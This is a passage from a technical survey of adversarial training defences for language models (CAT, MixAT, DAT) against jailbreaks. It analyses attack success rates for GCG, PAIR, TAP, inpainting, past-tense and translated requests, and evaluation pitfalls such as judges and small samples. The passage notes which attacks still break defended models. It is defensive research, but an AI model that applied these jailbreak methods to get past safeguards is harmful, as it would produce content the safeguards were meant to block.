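| Gemma 2B | 21.7% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

CAT lowered the attacks' average success rate on every model, which confirms that its protection extends to text attacks. Compared with CAT, ER-CAT did not improve both average robustness and average usefulness on any model. It made Llama 2 and Qwen more robust with little loss of usefulness. On Llama 2, GCG's success rate fell from 23.6% to 15.6% and PAIR's from 13.4% to 4.6%. Vicuna became much more useful, but all six attacks succeeded more often, and PAIR's success rate rose from 7.8% to 16%. Llama 3.1's win rate fell by 16 points, and its average robustness did not improve.

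Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT gives a better balance between robustness and usefulness. Their comparison can't show that the penalty is responsible, because they also lowered the weight on the towards and away terms from 0.5 in CAT to 0.1 in ER-CAT. Less weight on refusing harmful requests would by itself tend to make a model more useful and less robust, which is what happened with Vicuna and Mistral. Running CAT with the lower weight and no penalty would separate the two effects.

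Changing the penalty's weight, β, also had no clear effect. On Qwen, GCG's success rate stayed between 14.2% and 18.8% as β rose from 0.2 to 1. On Vicuna, it was 13.8% at the lowest β, 30% at 0.6 and 16.2% at the highest. Fu and Wang suspect that the optimiser, AdamW, cancels much of the change by rescaling the gradients. That would explain the results if the penalty dominates the updates to the embedding matrix, because the rescaled updates would then be almost the same at any weight. Even so, these experiments provide only weak evidence that evening out the singular values protects a language model.

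### Training on short suffixes against long ones

The theory grew out of earlier work on a different question: whether a model must train on long adversarial suffixes to resist them. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, analysed a linear transformer that trains with M_train perturbed examples at the end of its prompt and then faces an attack with M_test of them. There is no embedding matrix, so training and testing use the same kind of perturbation. They bound the error under attack by

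$$O(d)+O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right)+O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right)$$

d is the number of dimensions of each example. The suffix lengths appear only in the last term, which depends on the ratio √M_test / M_train. To keep the bound the same, the training suffix therefore needs to grow only with the square root of the attack suffix's length. For example, if the attacker's suffix becomes four times as long, the training suffix needs to be only twice as long. The result assumes that neither suffix is much longer than the rest of the prompt, and because it omits constants, it can't give an exact number of tokens.

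Fu and colleagues tested the relation by training five language models on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacking them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. Training on 20-token suffixes lowered the success rates of suffix attacks by at least 30% in every setting, including attacks with 120-token suffixes. The training used real text, so the experiment does not test CAT.

GCG's success rate correlated with the predicted ratio on all five models, with a coefficient above 0.7 on each. This supports the general trend but not the square root specifically. Longer training suffixes generally made models more robust, and longer attacks are generally stronger, so other ratios of the two lengths could fit as well. For suffix attacks not used in training, the correlation was significant on some models and absent on others. In some of these cases, the attacks almost never succeeded, so there was little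 variation to explain.

The length of the training suffixes mattered less for attacks that don't use a suffix. Training on 20-token suffixes cut PAIR's success rate on Vicuna from 84% to 42%, but training on 50-token suffixes cut it only to 55%. DeepInception's success rate on the same model fell from 76% to zero with 20-token suffixes and stayed at zero with longer ones. Fu and colleagues suggest that suffix attacks and other jailbreaks may work through different mechanisms. If so, a theory of suffix attacks explains only part of the protection.

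### How far the theory reaches

Later theory has removed some of the simplifications. In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, Kumano (2026) studied multi-layer linear transformers that sort inputs into two classes. The attacker shifts the query instead of the examples. After adversarial training on many tasks, a deep enough model can approach the lowest possible error under attack on new tasks, using only unaltered examples. A model trained without attacks can't do this, even with unlimited data.

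The best solution again resembles ridge regression. If μ is the average difference that identifies a class and Σ describes the random variation around it, the best classifier without an attacker weights the input by Σ⁻¹μ. With an attacker, the weights become (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ grows with the attack radius. Kumano also proves that, under mild conditions, robustness lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs even with unlimited data. But the attacker shifts the same kind of input in training and testing, so the result doesn't explain why training on perturbed embeddings protects against text attacks.

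All of these models are linear, and their tasks are to predict a number or choose between two classes. The attacker tries only to cause errors, whereas CAT's perturbation is chosen to produce a particular harmful reply. The theory doesn't model the meaning of a request, refusals or the difference between harmful and harmless requests. It shows that training in one space can provide protection in another, but not that this is how CAT protects a chat model.

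Experiments on real models suggest another possible explanation. Yu and colleagues found that successful text attacks move a model's activations away from its refusal direction. If embedding attacks do the same, a model that learns to refuse despite them should also resist text attacks that work this way. Their tests on Llama 3 8B partly support this idea. With the refusal direction removed, the CAT model complied with fewer harmful requests than the original model did, but still with more than a third of them. CAT therefore seems to make refusal depend less on this direction, but the model still relies on it heavily.

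### Attacks without a radius

CAT's protection is also limited within embedding space, where attacks with no limit on the perturbation's radius broke every CAT and CAPO model that Xhonneux and colleagues tested. These attacks pushed the loss on the harmful reply well below the level at which the models began to comply with all the requests.

Xhonneux and colleagues used this experiment to check for gradient obfuscation, in which a defence seems strong only because it makes gradients useless to the attacker. The unrestricted attack used gradients and succeeded, so they concluded that obfuscation was not a problem. This makes the robustness they measured within the radius more credible.

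The result also shows that training did not remove the models' ability to produce the harmful replies. This is consistent with Fu and Wang's bound, which grows with the square of the attacker's radius ρ and so gives no guarantee against unlimited shifts. An attacker limited to text has to find real tokens with a similar effect. The experiment doesn't show whether such tokens exist, though merely rewording a request sometimes works. Low GCG success rates after CAT may mean that few such inputs remain, or that the search is too weak to find them, as with the earlier attacks that Carlini and colleagues tested.

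## Measuring robustness against attacks not used in training

GCG rarely succeeds against most CAT models, but later tests with other attacks found them less robust. They mostly resist suffixes and fixed templates, but attacks that reword the request often succeed. Published attack success rates vary widely between papers, even for the same model, partly because many were measured on 40 requests with a single run of each attack.

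### What makes a test held out

A held-out test uses requests that were not in the training data, a type of attack that was not used in training, or an attacker who adapts to the defence.

CAT uses HarmBench's training requests, and the usual test uses HarmBench's test requests, which are new but similar in style and subject. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that such similarity can make a model look more robust than it is.

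An attack is held out only if the defence did not train on it, so the held-out attacks differ between defences. CAT and LAT do not train on any text attacks, so every text attack is held out for them. R2D2 trains on GCG, MixAT on paraphrasing, and DAT on prompts from a diffusion language model.

An attack can also resemble the training by aiming for the same opening words in the reply. GCG and AutoDAN optimise for a fixed opening supplied with the dataset, such as "Sure, here is". A model trained against the same openings may learn to avoid them rather than the harmful answers. Beyer and colleagues use this to explain why R2D2 resists AutoDAN but remains vulnerable to PAIR, which depends much less on a fixed opening. CAT also trains against fixed replies from HarmBench, so it may have the same weakness.

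An adaptive attacker studies the defence and designs an attack around it. PAIR and TAP adapt only in a narrow sense, because they follow the same procedure against every defence.

### The worst-case success rate

Someone who wants a harmful answer can try one attack after another, which is why the worst-case success rate counts every request that at least one attack breaks. With n requests, and s equal to 1 when attack a succeeds on request i and 0 otherwise, the rate is

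$$W=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_a s_{ia}$$

The table gives an invented example with five requests and three attacks.

| Request | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | – | – | Success |
| 2 | Success | Success | – | Success |
| 3 | – | Success | – | Success |
| 4 | – | – | Success | Success |
| 5 | – | – | – | – |
| Success rate | 40% | 40% | 20% | 80% |

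Each attack breaks at most two requests, but together they break four. The worst-case rate can't be lower than the highest single-attack rate or higher than the sum of the single-attack rates. It equals the highest single-attack rate only when the most successful attack breaks every request that any other attack breaks.

For *MIXAT*, Dékány and colleagues tested the published CAT version of Zephyr 7B with seven kinds of prompt, including plain requests. The most successful, PAIR and TAP, each worked on 17 of 40 requests, but at least one of the seven worked on 28, a worst-case rate of 70%. Testing with PAIR alone would have missed 11 of those 28. If the attacks had succeeded independently, the expected worst-case rate would have been about 83%, so they tended to work on the same requests.

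Adding an attack to the suite can raise the attack success rate but not lower it. The measured rate is therefore a lower limit on what a determined attacker could achieve, and rates from different suites are not directly comparable.

### The original results

Xhonneux and colleagues tested their models on 40 requests. Each cell below gives the success rate before and after training. The in-context attack puts 64 examples of compliance in the prompt before the harmful request.

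| Model and training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | In-context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% | 42% → 0% |
| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 70% → 17.5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 12.5% | 42% → 0% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% | 85% → 0% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 25% → 0% | 12.5% → 0% | 40% → 0% | 85% → 17.5% |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% | 100% → 0% |
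| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 75% → 5% | 60% → 0% | 87.5% → 10% | 97.5% → 0% |
| Llama 2 7B, CAT | 42.5% → 5% | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

CAT cut GCG's success rate sharply on all five models, but its effect on PAIR was mixed. After training, PAIR succeeded as often as before on Phi-3-mini and almost as often on Mistral. PAIR never succeeded on Llama 2, before or after training, so that result doesn't show whether CAT helps against PAIR.

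R2D2 stopped GCG and AutoDAN completely on the same requests, but PAIR succeeded on 60% of them and the in-context attack on 42.5%. The paper's text, however, gives 40% for PAIR against R2D2, and its results table labels the Zephyr model as CAPO, although the text and the table of training settings describe it as CAT. The claim that CAPO made Phi-3-mini 100% robust also leaves out the in-context attack, which succeeded on seven of the 40 requests.

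### Later tests

Dékány and colleagues added TAP, PAP and human-written jailbreaks to the attacks in their retests. The first five rows below compare each original model with its retrained CAT version. The last three rows give rates for models that other teams published.

| Model | PAP | TAP | PAIR | AutoDAN | GCG | Human-written | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, CAT | 45% → 30% | 47.5% → 47.5% | 67.5% → 70% | 22.5% → 0% | 47.5% → 7.5% | 82.5% → 5% | 90% → 82.5% |
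| Llama 3.1 8B, CAT | 67.5% → 37.5% | 55% → 50% | 77.5% → 75% | 97.5% → 2.5% | 57.5% → 20% | 100% → 5% | 100% → 82.5% |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 77.5% → 60% | 90% → 80% | 95% → 80% | 95% → 7.5% | 80% → 37.5% | 100% → 32.5% | 100% → 95% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, CAT | 57.5% → 30% | 75% → 62.5% | 82.5% → 72.5% | 37.5% → 0% | 70% → 5% | 100% → 2.5% | 100% → 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, CAT | 60% → 27.5% | 87.5% → 40% | 97.5% → 65% | 17.5% → 0% | 70% → 12.5% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 82.5% |
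| Zephyr 7B, published CAT | 40% | 42.5% | 42.5% | 2.5% | 5% | 5% | 70% |
| Zephyr 7B, published R2D2 | 65% | 15% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 0% | 45% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, published LAT | 22.5% | 10% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 40% |

On both Llama models, CAT made almost no difference to TAP and PAIR. It worked much better against AutoDAN, GCG and human-written jailbreaks. This pattern fits the explanation about fixed openings, but these experiments don't rule out other differences between the attacks as the cause. Two more attacks, tested on some models, followed the same pattern. On the retrained CAT version of Llama 3, the success rate of the suffix attack BEAST fell from 12.5% to zero, and that of an improved version of the in-context attack fell from 94% to zero.

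PAIR's success rate against the published CAT version of Zephyr rose from 10% in the original paper to 42.5% in the retest. Much of this increase may be due to chance, because when Dékány and colleagues repeated PAIR twice on the same model, it succeeded 17.5% and 5% of the time. Their three runs average 21.7%, close to the 20.8% they measured on 240 requests, so PAIR probably succeeds on about one request in five in that set-up.

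R2D2's rate under PAIR instead fell from 60% to 7.5%, but it rose to 87.5% when Dékány and colleagues switched to 40 harmful requests from XSTest. Its worst-case rate over plain requests, PAP, TAP and PAIR was 95%, the same as for the undefended Zephyr. On the same XSTest requests, the published CAT model had a rate of 0% under PAIR and a worst-case rate of 35%. R2D2 is the clearest case in these tests of a defence that looked strong on one set of requests and failed on another.

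CAT's results against GCG have also varied. Zhang and colleagues found that GCG succeeded 30% of the time against the published CAT version of Llama 2, compared with 5% in the original CAT paper. In their tests, GCG succeeded 32.5% of the time against Llama 2 without CAT, so CAT appeared to stop the attack on only one more request. They did not run PAIR or report a worst-case rate.

Hu and colleagues reported the highest rates, testing Llama 3 8B on 100 requests from another benchmark, JailbreakBench. Their attacks included inpainting, in which a diffusion language model writes prompts to fit a given harmful reply. They tested their own version of the CAT model, altered to have no perturbation radius, and the LAT model that Sheshadri and colleagues published.

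| Attack | Original model | CAT | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 39% | 4% | 9% |
| PAIR | 30% | 13% | 15% |
| Best-of-N | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain request, 1,000 answers | 33% | 0% | 1% |
| Inpainting | 98% | 88% | 94% |
| Worst case | 100% | 88% | 94% |

Inpainting accounts for nearly all of the vulnerability. Without it, the worst-case rate would have been between 13% and 17% for CAT and between 15% and 25% for LAT. Inpainting draws on 1,024 prompts, and a request counts as broken if any of them works. But the number of tries alone can't explain the difference, because Best-of-N had 1,000 tries per request and never succeeded against either defence.

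The LAT model's worst-case rate was 40% in Dékány and colleagues' tests and 94% in Hu and colleagues', although both tested the same weights. Their rates for individual attacks were much closer, at 0% and 9% for GCG and 20% and 15% for PAIR. Yu and colleagues, using 400 requests, had found 9.1% for GCG and 20.7% for PAIR. LAT's protection against these two attacks therefore seems fairly well established. The large disagreement is about what happens when the tests include a different kind of attack.

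### Attackers who adapt

Xhonneux and colleagues also ran the "simple adaptive" attack, which combines a hand-written template with automated search. It succeeded on every request against the original Phi-3-mini and on none against the CAT and CAPO versions. It also failed on all 39 requests tested against the CAT version of Zephyr. However, they used the commands from the attack's public repository, so they don't appear to have redesigned it to exploit weaknesses in CAT. Their unrestricted embedding attack, which broke every model, is closer to an attack by someone who has the weights and knows how the defence works.

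An attacker without a model's weights could develop attacks on a similar public model. Dékány and colleagues took prompts that PAIR and TAP had generated against the CAT version of Zephyr and tried them on Llama 3.

| Prompts written against | Llama 3, original: TAP | Llama 3, original: PAIR | Llama 3, CAT: TAP | Llama 3, CAT: PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, original | 17.5% | 20% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
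| Zephyr, CAT | 22.5% | 22.5% | 47.5% | 45% |

Prompts written against one CAT model worked on the other about twice as often as on the undefended Llama 3. Dékány and colleagues emphasise that attacks generally transfer less well to adversarially trained models, but this exception suggests that CAT leaves similar weaknesses in different models, which an attacker could find on a public one. The evidence comes from only one pair of models, but the pattern appears with both attacks.

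None of the retests by Dékány, Zhang or Hu and their colleagues involved people who could talk to the model and revise their approach. The "human-written" jailbreaks are fixed templates, so the worst-case rates do not measure what a skilled person could achieve over a long conversation.

### What moves the figures

Some of the disagreement between papers comes from details of the attack code. A tokenizer can merge the end of a request and the start of a suffix into one token. GCG may then find a token sequence that works but that no typed text can produce, and counting it as a success makes the attack look stronger than it is. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which introduced a toolbox for testing models, describes a check of 750,000 candidate prompts from 3,000 GCG runs. Checking the whole conversation at once caught 2% more impossible sequences than existing filters, and the problem affected 94%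 of runs.

Other errors make an attack look weaker. If the code puts the target reply one whitespace token away from where the model would normally start it, GCG wastes computation on forcing an unnatural sequence. According to Beyer and colleagues, this mistake can lower GCG's success rate against Llama 2 by 28%. They also varied the set-up for Llama 3.1 8B, which had no adversarial training, only in ways that a careful researcher might choose.

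| Set-up | GCG success rate |
|---|---|
| Meta's chat template, strict token filter, 16-bit weights | 77% |
| Hugging Face's default template | 85% |
| Token filter from a widely used GCG implementation | 78% |
| Non-ASCII characters allowed in the suffix | 73% |
| 8-bit weights | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

The chat template is the fixed text that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and the system message is a set of instructions placed before the conversation. Leaving out the system message changed the result by 30 points, more than the effect of many defences. *AdversariaLLM* points out that an adversarially trained model may look robust with the system message used in training, but with a different one it may become less robust and also refuse fewer harmless requests.

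Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Dékány and colleagues trained and tested a CAT version of Zephyr with 4-bit weights and found a worst-case rate of 67.5%. A version trained without quantisation had a rate of 87.5% when tested with 4-bit weights and 90% when tested without quantisation. They conclude that quantisation slightly improves robustness. But repeated attacks on a single CAT model had given worst-case rates from 40% to 70%, so one run of each version is weak evidence.

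#### The judge

Beyer and colleagues graded the same 5.3 million answers with two common judge models, from HarmBench and StrongREJECT. The attack success rates from the two judges differed by up to 25% for particular attacks. They also differed by up to 24% for particular models, even though all four models compared were derived from Mistral 7B. A defence can therefore look better or worse because one judge misgrades its answers.

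Adversarially trained models are especially prone to this because training changes how they phrase their answers. Xhonneux and colleagues graded the in-context attack by hand because some outputs were so unlike human text that they might have confused the classifier.

The wording of a refusal could also affect a judge's verdict. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 judge models and found that apologetic phrasing alone could shift their preferences by up to 98%. Larger judges were not consistently better, and combining several judges reduced the problem but did not remove it. The 98% figure refers to which source of text a judge considers safer, so it can't be read as an error in attack success rates. But CAT trains models to begin refusals with "Sorry", and a judge swayed by apologies could miss a harmful answer that follows one.

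#### Budget and repeated sampling

An attack with more tries will usually succeed more often. Dékány and colleagues let PAIR run 20 conversations of three rounds each, for up to 60 prompts per request, while Hu and colleagues ran one conversation of 20 rounds. The two studies also used different attacker models, judges and requests. PAIR's success rate against the undefended Llama 3 was 67.5% in Dékány's study and 30% in Hu's, so it is hard to compare their rates for the CAT versions, which were 70% and 13%.

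The way a program picks the model's tokens also matters. Many tests use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token and so should give the same answer every time. Real chatbots usually pick at random according to the model's probabilities, and a setting called the temperature controls how much the choices vary. If a prompt has a probability q of getting a harmful answer, the probability of at least one harmful answer in k independent tries is

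$$1-(1-q)^k$$

If each sampled answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer is about 10% in ten independent tries and nearly 100% in a thousand. Testing a single greedy answer could miss this weakness. Dékány and colleagues saw a mild version of this effect when they sampled ten answers per prompt from a Llama 3 model trained with MixAT. Raising the temperature hardly changed the average success rate under GCG, but it made at least one harmful answer among the ten more likely.

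Repeated sampling also gives the judge more chances to err. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, an attack with 60 independent tries will appear to succeed on 45% of requests even if it never works. Beyer and colleagues therefore want papers to distinguish attacks that get one try from those that get many, and to correct the many-try results for the judge's error rate. This problem probably did not inflate all of Hu and colleagues' results. Best-of-N produced 100,000 answers from their CAT model, and the judge marked none as harmful. The judge could still be less accurate on the longer or stranger answers that other attacks produce.

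### How much 40 requests can show

Even a perfect attack and judge would leave uncertainty about which requests the researchers happened to choose. Suppose an attack would succeed on a share p of all similar requests. The probability that it fails on 40 requests drawn at random is (1 − p)⁴⁰. A standard 95% confidence interval, the Clopper–Pearson interval, rules out values of p that would make such an extreme result less than 2.5% likely. The upper limit for zero successes is therefore

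$$p=1-0.025^{1/40}\approx 0.088$$

A measured rate of 0% on 40 requests is compatible with a true rate of nearly 9%. The same method gives the other intervals in the table.

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 40 | 0% | 0% to 9% |
| 5 of 40 | 12.5% | 4% to 27% |
| 17 of 40 | 42.5% | 27% to 59% |
| 28 of 40 | 70% | 53% to 83% |
| 135 of 240 | 56% | 50% to 63% |
| 88 of 100 | 88% | 80% to 94% |
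| 94 of 100 | 94% | 87% to 98% |

The fourth and fifth rows are worst-case results for the published CAT version of Zephyr. Dékány and colleagues left GCG out of the larger test because attacking all 240 requests would have taken six days on an A100 for each model. They consider the 40 requests a good substitute for the full set, since the defences ranked in the same order on both. That is reasonable for comparing defences with large differences, but PAIR's rate fell by half, from 42.5% on the 40 requests to 20.8% on all 240, so the small set is unreliable for estimating individual rates.

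The last two rows are Hu and colleagues' worst-case rates for CAT and LAT. Their intervals overlap, so the gap of six percentage points is weak evidence that CAT is more robust. Comparing the results request by request would be more informative, because both models faced the same requests. If six requests broke only LAT and none broke only CAT, a standard test would give a p-value of 0.03. With five requests instead of six, it would be 0.06. On a set of 40 requests, two defences must therefore differ by at least six requests, or 15 percentage points, for the gap to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Many published differences between CAT and its successors are smaller than that.

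These intervals are also too narrow, because the calculation leaves out the randomness of the attacks and treats the first 40 entries of a benchmark as if they were a random sample of requests.

Small tests make research faster and cheaper, and even 50 requests can reveal a large effect, as Beyer and colleagues acknowledge. For example, GCG's success rate on Zephyr fell from 75% to 5% in the original CAT paper, and the two intervals are far apart. The problem arises when papers use the same small sets to rank defences that perform similarly.

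### Proposals for better tests

Four of the five people who developed CAT also co-wrote *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, which cites their own 40-request test as an example of a small sample. It recommends that every benchmark have a small fixed subset for development and a full set for the main claims. It also recommends reporting confidence intervals, using at least two judges and checking about 100 answers by hand for each new attack or defence. Benchmark creators could release new held-out requests every few months so that developers can't tune their models to a fixed set.

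The *AdversariaLLM* toolbox addresses the differences in code. It includes 12 attacks and 13 judges, and records the number of queries, the time and the computation each attack uses. It also reduces errors caused by processing several prompts at once, which programs often do to save time but which can change the answers even under greedy decoding. For Llama 3.1 8B, the toolbox reproduced the answer from a single-prompt run 71% of the time, compared with 19% for the standard code. Hu and colleagues used the toolbox for their tests. Its main limits are that it focuses on open models and doesn't directly support defences added outside the model, such as filters.

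*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) proposes treating repeated sampling as part of the attack. An attacker with a fixed compute budget can use it to improve one prompt or to sample more answers from a weaker prompt. A full GCG run uses 256,000 forward passes, enough to generate 512 answers of 500 tokens each. A test that uses the whole budget on the prompt and then samples one answer may underestimate the risk. A fair comparison would let the attacker choose the best split between improving the prompt and sampling answers for each defence.

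*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) proposes adding narrower problems with clear success criteria, along with shared leaderboards. Current tests measure both whether a model resists manipulation and whether its answer is harmful, and people can disagree about what counts as harmful. The paper also criticises the emphasis on breaking commercial models, because other researchers often can't reproduce those results.

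Testing could take less compute with proxies such as the embedding attacks and plain requests that Beyer and colleagues tested in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*. Hu and colleagues used similar proxies to choose which of their models to test fully. For CAT, however, both proxies are too similar to the training, which uses plain harmful requests with perturbed embeddings. The CAT models that Dékány and colleagues retrained complied with at most 2.5% of plain requests, yet their worst-case rates ranged from 67.5% to 95%. A proxy can help developers discard weak models early, but a good score on it is weak evidence of how a CAT model will respond to a reworded request.

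## Widening the set of training prompts

Because CAT is weak against reworded requests, researchers changed the prompts it trains on. MixAT perturbs paraphrases, and DAT perturbs generated prompts. In their developers' tests, both had much lower worst-case attack success rates than CAT, but most of the improvement was against attacks that resemble the prompts each method trained on.

### Two sources of error

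Hu and colleagues trace CAT's weakness to the difference between the prompts in a training set and all the prompts that people might send. Let q̃ be the distribution of prompts x together with the harmful replies ŷ that follow them in natural language. For one such pair, the robust loss is the inner maximum of adversarial training:

$$\ell_{\text{rob}}(x,\hat y;\theta)=\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,\hat y)$$

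Averaging this loss over the whole distribution gives the population robust risk, and averaging it over the n pairs in the training set gives the empirical robust risk:

$$R_{\text{pop}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,\hat y)\sim\tilde q}\big[\ell_{\text{rob}}(x,\hat y;\theta)\big],\qquad R_{\text{emp}}(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_{\text{rob}}(x_i,\hat y_i;\theta)$$

Training doesn't compute even the empirical risk exactly, because a few inner steps may miss the worst perturbation. If R̂ is the average loss with the perturbations that the inner steps actually find, the total error is

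$$R_{\text{pop}}-\hat R=\underbrace{(R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{emp}})}_{\text{approximation error}}+\underbrace{(R_{\text{emp}}-\hat R)}_{\text{optimisation error}}$$

Hu and colleagues define the two errors in words, and this sum follows from their definitions. They argue that earlier methods reduced the optimisation error but neglected the approximation error.

Suppose that 70% of harmful requests are in the present tense, 20% are in the past tense and 10% are in another language, and that a model's robust loss on them is 0.1, 3 and 4 respectively. If the training set contains only present-tense requests, the empirical risk is 0.1, but the population risk is 0.07 + 0.6 + 0.4, or 1.07. Extra inner steps would only make the estimate of 0.1 more accurate. CAT's small shifts can't produce the missing requests either, because rewording a request replaces whole words and usually changes the number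 of tokens.

The two errors are harder to separate in Hu and colleagues' own experiments, which had no perturbation radius, so a perturbation could in principle turn a request into any other text with the same number of tokens. The true maximum would then depend very little on the starting prompt, and a failure on a reworded request of the same length would be an optimisation error. New prompts here mainly give the inner steps new starting points.

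### Past-tense and translated requests

Hu and colleagues' first example of a neglected phrasing is the past tense. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn 100 harmful requests into questions about the past, with up to 20 versions of each. They counted an attack as successful if any version worked. R2D2 had been trained against gibberish suffixes, but this did not protect it against the change of tense. It complied with 23% of the original requests and 98% of the reworded ones when GPT-4 was the judge, and with 21% and 56% when Llama 3 70B was the judge.

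R2D2 is probably weak to rewording in general, not just to the past tense, because questions about the future also succeeded 94% of the time with the GPT-4 judge and 65% with the Llama judge. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not test CAT, or the Zephyr model without R2D2's training, so their results don't show how much adversarial training helped.

The other example is translation. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, found that GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of harmful requests in English but with nearly half after translation into languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Trying several such languages for each request raised the rate to about 79%.

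Developers can close a gap like this once they know about it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, then tested it on 50 others. When these refusals made up 5% of the training data, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 0%, but the model also refused more harmless requests. MixAT and DAT are meant to cover many phrasings at once, so that developers don't need a separate dataset for each.

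### MixAT: perturbing paraphrases

Dékány and colleagues generated MixAT's paraphrases with PAP, choosing at random from its 40 persuasion strategies. If R(x) is the set of paraphrases of request x, and B(x, ε) contains every perturbed version of x within the radius ε, MixAT trains on points from

$$N_{\text{MixAT}}(x)=R(x)+B(0,\varepsilon)=\{\,x'+\delta \;:\; x'\in R(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

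Dékány and colleagues compared it with DualAT, which trains on paraphrases and perturbations separately:

$$N_{\text{DualAT}}(x)=R(x)\cup B(x,\varepsilon)$$

If a request has 40 paraphrases, MixAT's set consists of 40 balls, one around each paraphrase, while DualAT's set contains the paraphrases only as 40 isolated points, plus one ball around the original request.

MixAT also has to train the model on original requests, so each batch contains perturbed paraphrases with probability α, the mixing rate, and perturbed original requests with probability 1 − α. The default α is 0.5. DualAT uses the same rate to choose between unperturbed paraphrases and perturbed original requests. Both methods use CAT's loss.

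The table gives worst-case success rates on 40 HarmBench requests. The suite consists of plain requests, PAP, TAP, PAIR, AutoDAN, GCG and human-written jailbreaks.

| Model | CAT, retrained | Paraphrases only | DualAT | MixAT | MixAT with GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 67.5% | 77.5% | 22.5% | 15% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 82.5% | 70% | 37.5% | 25% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.5% | 67.5% | – | 12.5% | – |
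| Mistral 7B | 95% | 100% | – | 52.5% | – |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 92.5% | 85% | – | 15% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.5% | 100% | – | 7.5% | – |

The paper gives MixAT's rate for Zephyr as 12.5% in the text and 15% in the main results table. The difference is one request, and three runs of the attacks on a MixAT version of Zephyr varied by more than that (12.5%, 17.5% and 15%). A more important discrepancy is that the paper's summary gives MixAT's worst-case rate as below 20%, which is not true for Llama 3 or Mistral.

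Dékány and colleagues also tested Zephyr on 240 requests, without GCG or the human-written jailbreaks. MixAT's worst-case rate was 6.7%, compared with 56.2% for the published CAT model. The same attacks had never succeeded against MixAT on the first 40 of those requests, so the smaller test had missed some weaknesses.

#### Why the combination works better

Paraphrases and perturbations protected Zephyr against different attacks. When Zephyr was trained on paraphrases alone, PAP succeeded on 2.5% of requests, TAP on 5% and PAIR on 15%, but GCG succeeded on 55% and human-written jailbreaks on 57.5%. With retrained CAT, GCG succeeded on 12.5% and human-written jailbreaks on none, but PAP, TAP and PAIR, which reword the request, succeeded on 25% to 55%. MixAT kept all five rates at 12.5% or less.

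MixAT protected Qwen2.5 32B more than the separate effects of paraphrase training and CAT would suggest. Training on paraphrases alone hardly helped. PAIR still succeeded on 92.5% of requests, and even PAP, the source of the training prompts, succeeded on 35%. Adding perturbations to the paraphrases cut these rates to 2.5% and zero. The model seems to have learned something about rewording from perturbed paraphrases that it didn't learn from ordinary paraphrases or CAT.

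Perturbing the paraphrases themselves, as MixAT does, also worked better than DualAT. Dékány and colleagues trained Zephyr with both methods at nine mixing rates from 0.1 to 0.9, and MixAT had the lower worst-case rate at eight of them. Even a few paraphrases greatly reduced the worst-case rate, from 75% with none to 22.5% at a mixing rate of 0.1.

Beyond that, the exact rate had no clear effect. The worst-case rate was 15% at the default of 0.5, 5% at 0.6 and 20% at 0.7. Each figure comes from 40 requests and a single training run, so these differences may be due to chance. The model trained only on perturbed paraphrases had no training on plain requests, and it complied with 7.5% of them.

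GCG remained MixAT's main weakness on most models, so Dékány and colleagues also tried adding GCG suffixes to some of the training requests. In this variant, 10% of the training samples are requests with GCG suffixes, 45% are paraphrases and 45% are plain requests, and perturbations are applied to all of them. The search for each suffix runs for 100 steps instead of the 500 in a full attack. GCG's success rate fell from 12.5% to 2.5% on Zephyr and from 22.5% to 2.5% on Llama 3, but the search made training take several times longer.

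### DAT: generating prompts from harmful replies

MixAT can only reword requests using its persuasion strategies. DAT instead starts from a harmful reply and generates prompts that could have led to it. An ordinary language model learns the probability of a reply given a prompt, so it isn't designed for this. A diffusion language model learns the joint distribution of prompts and replies, so it can fill in the prompt while the reply is held fixed. The inpainting attack generates its prompts in the same way.

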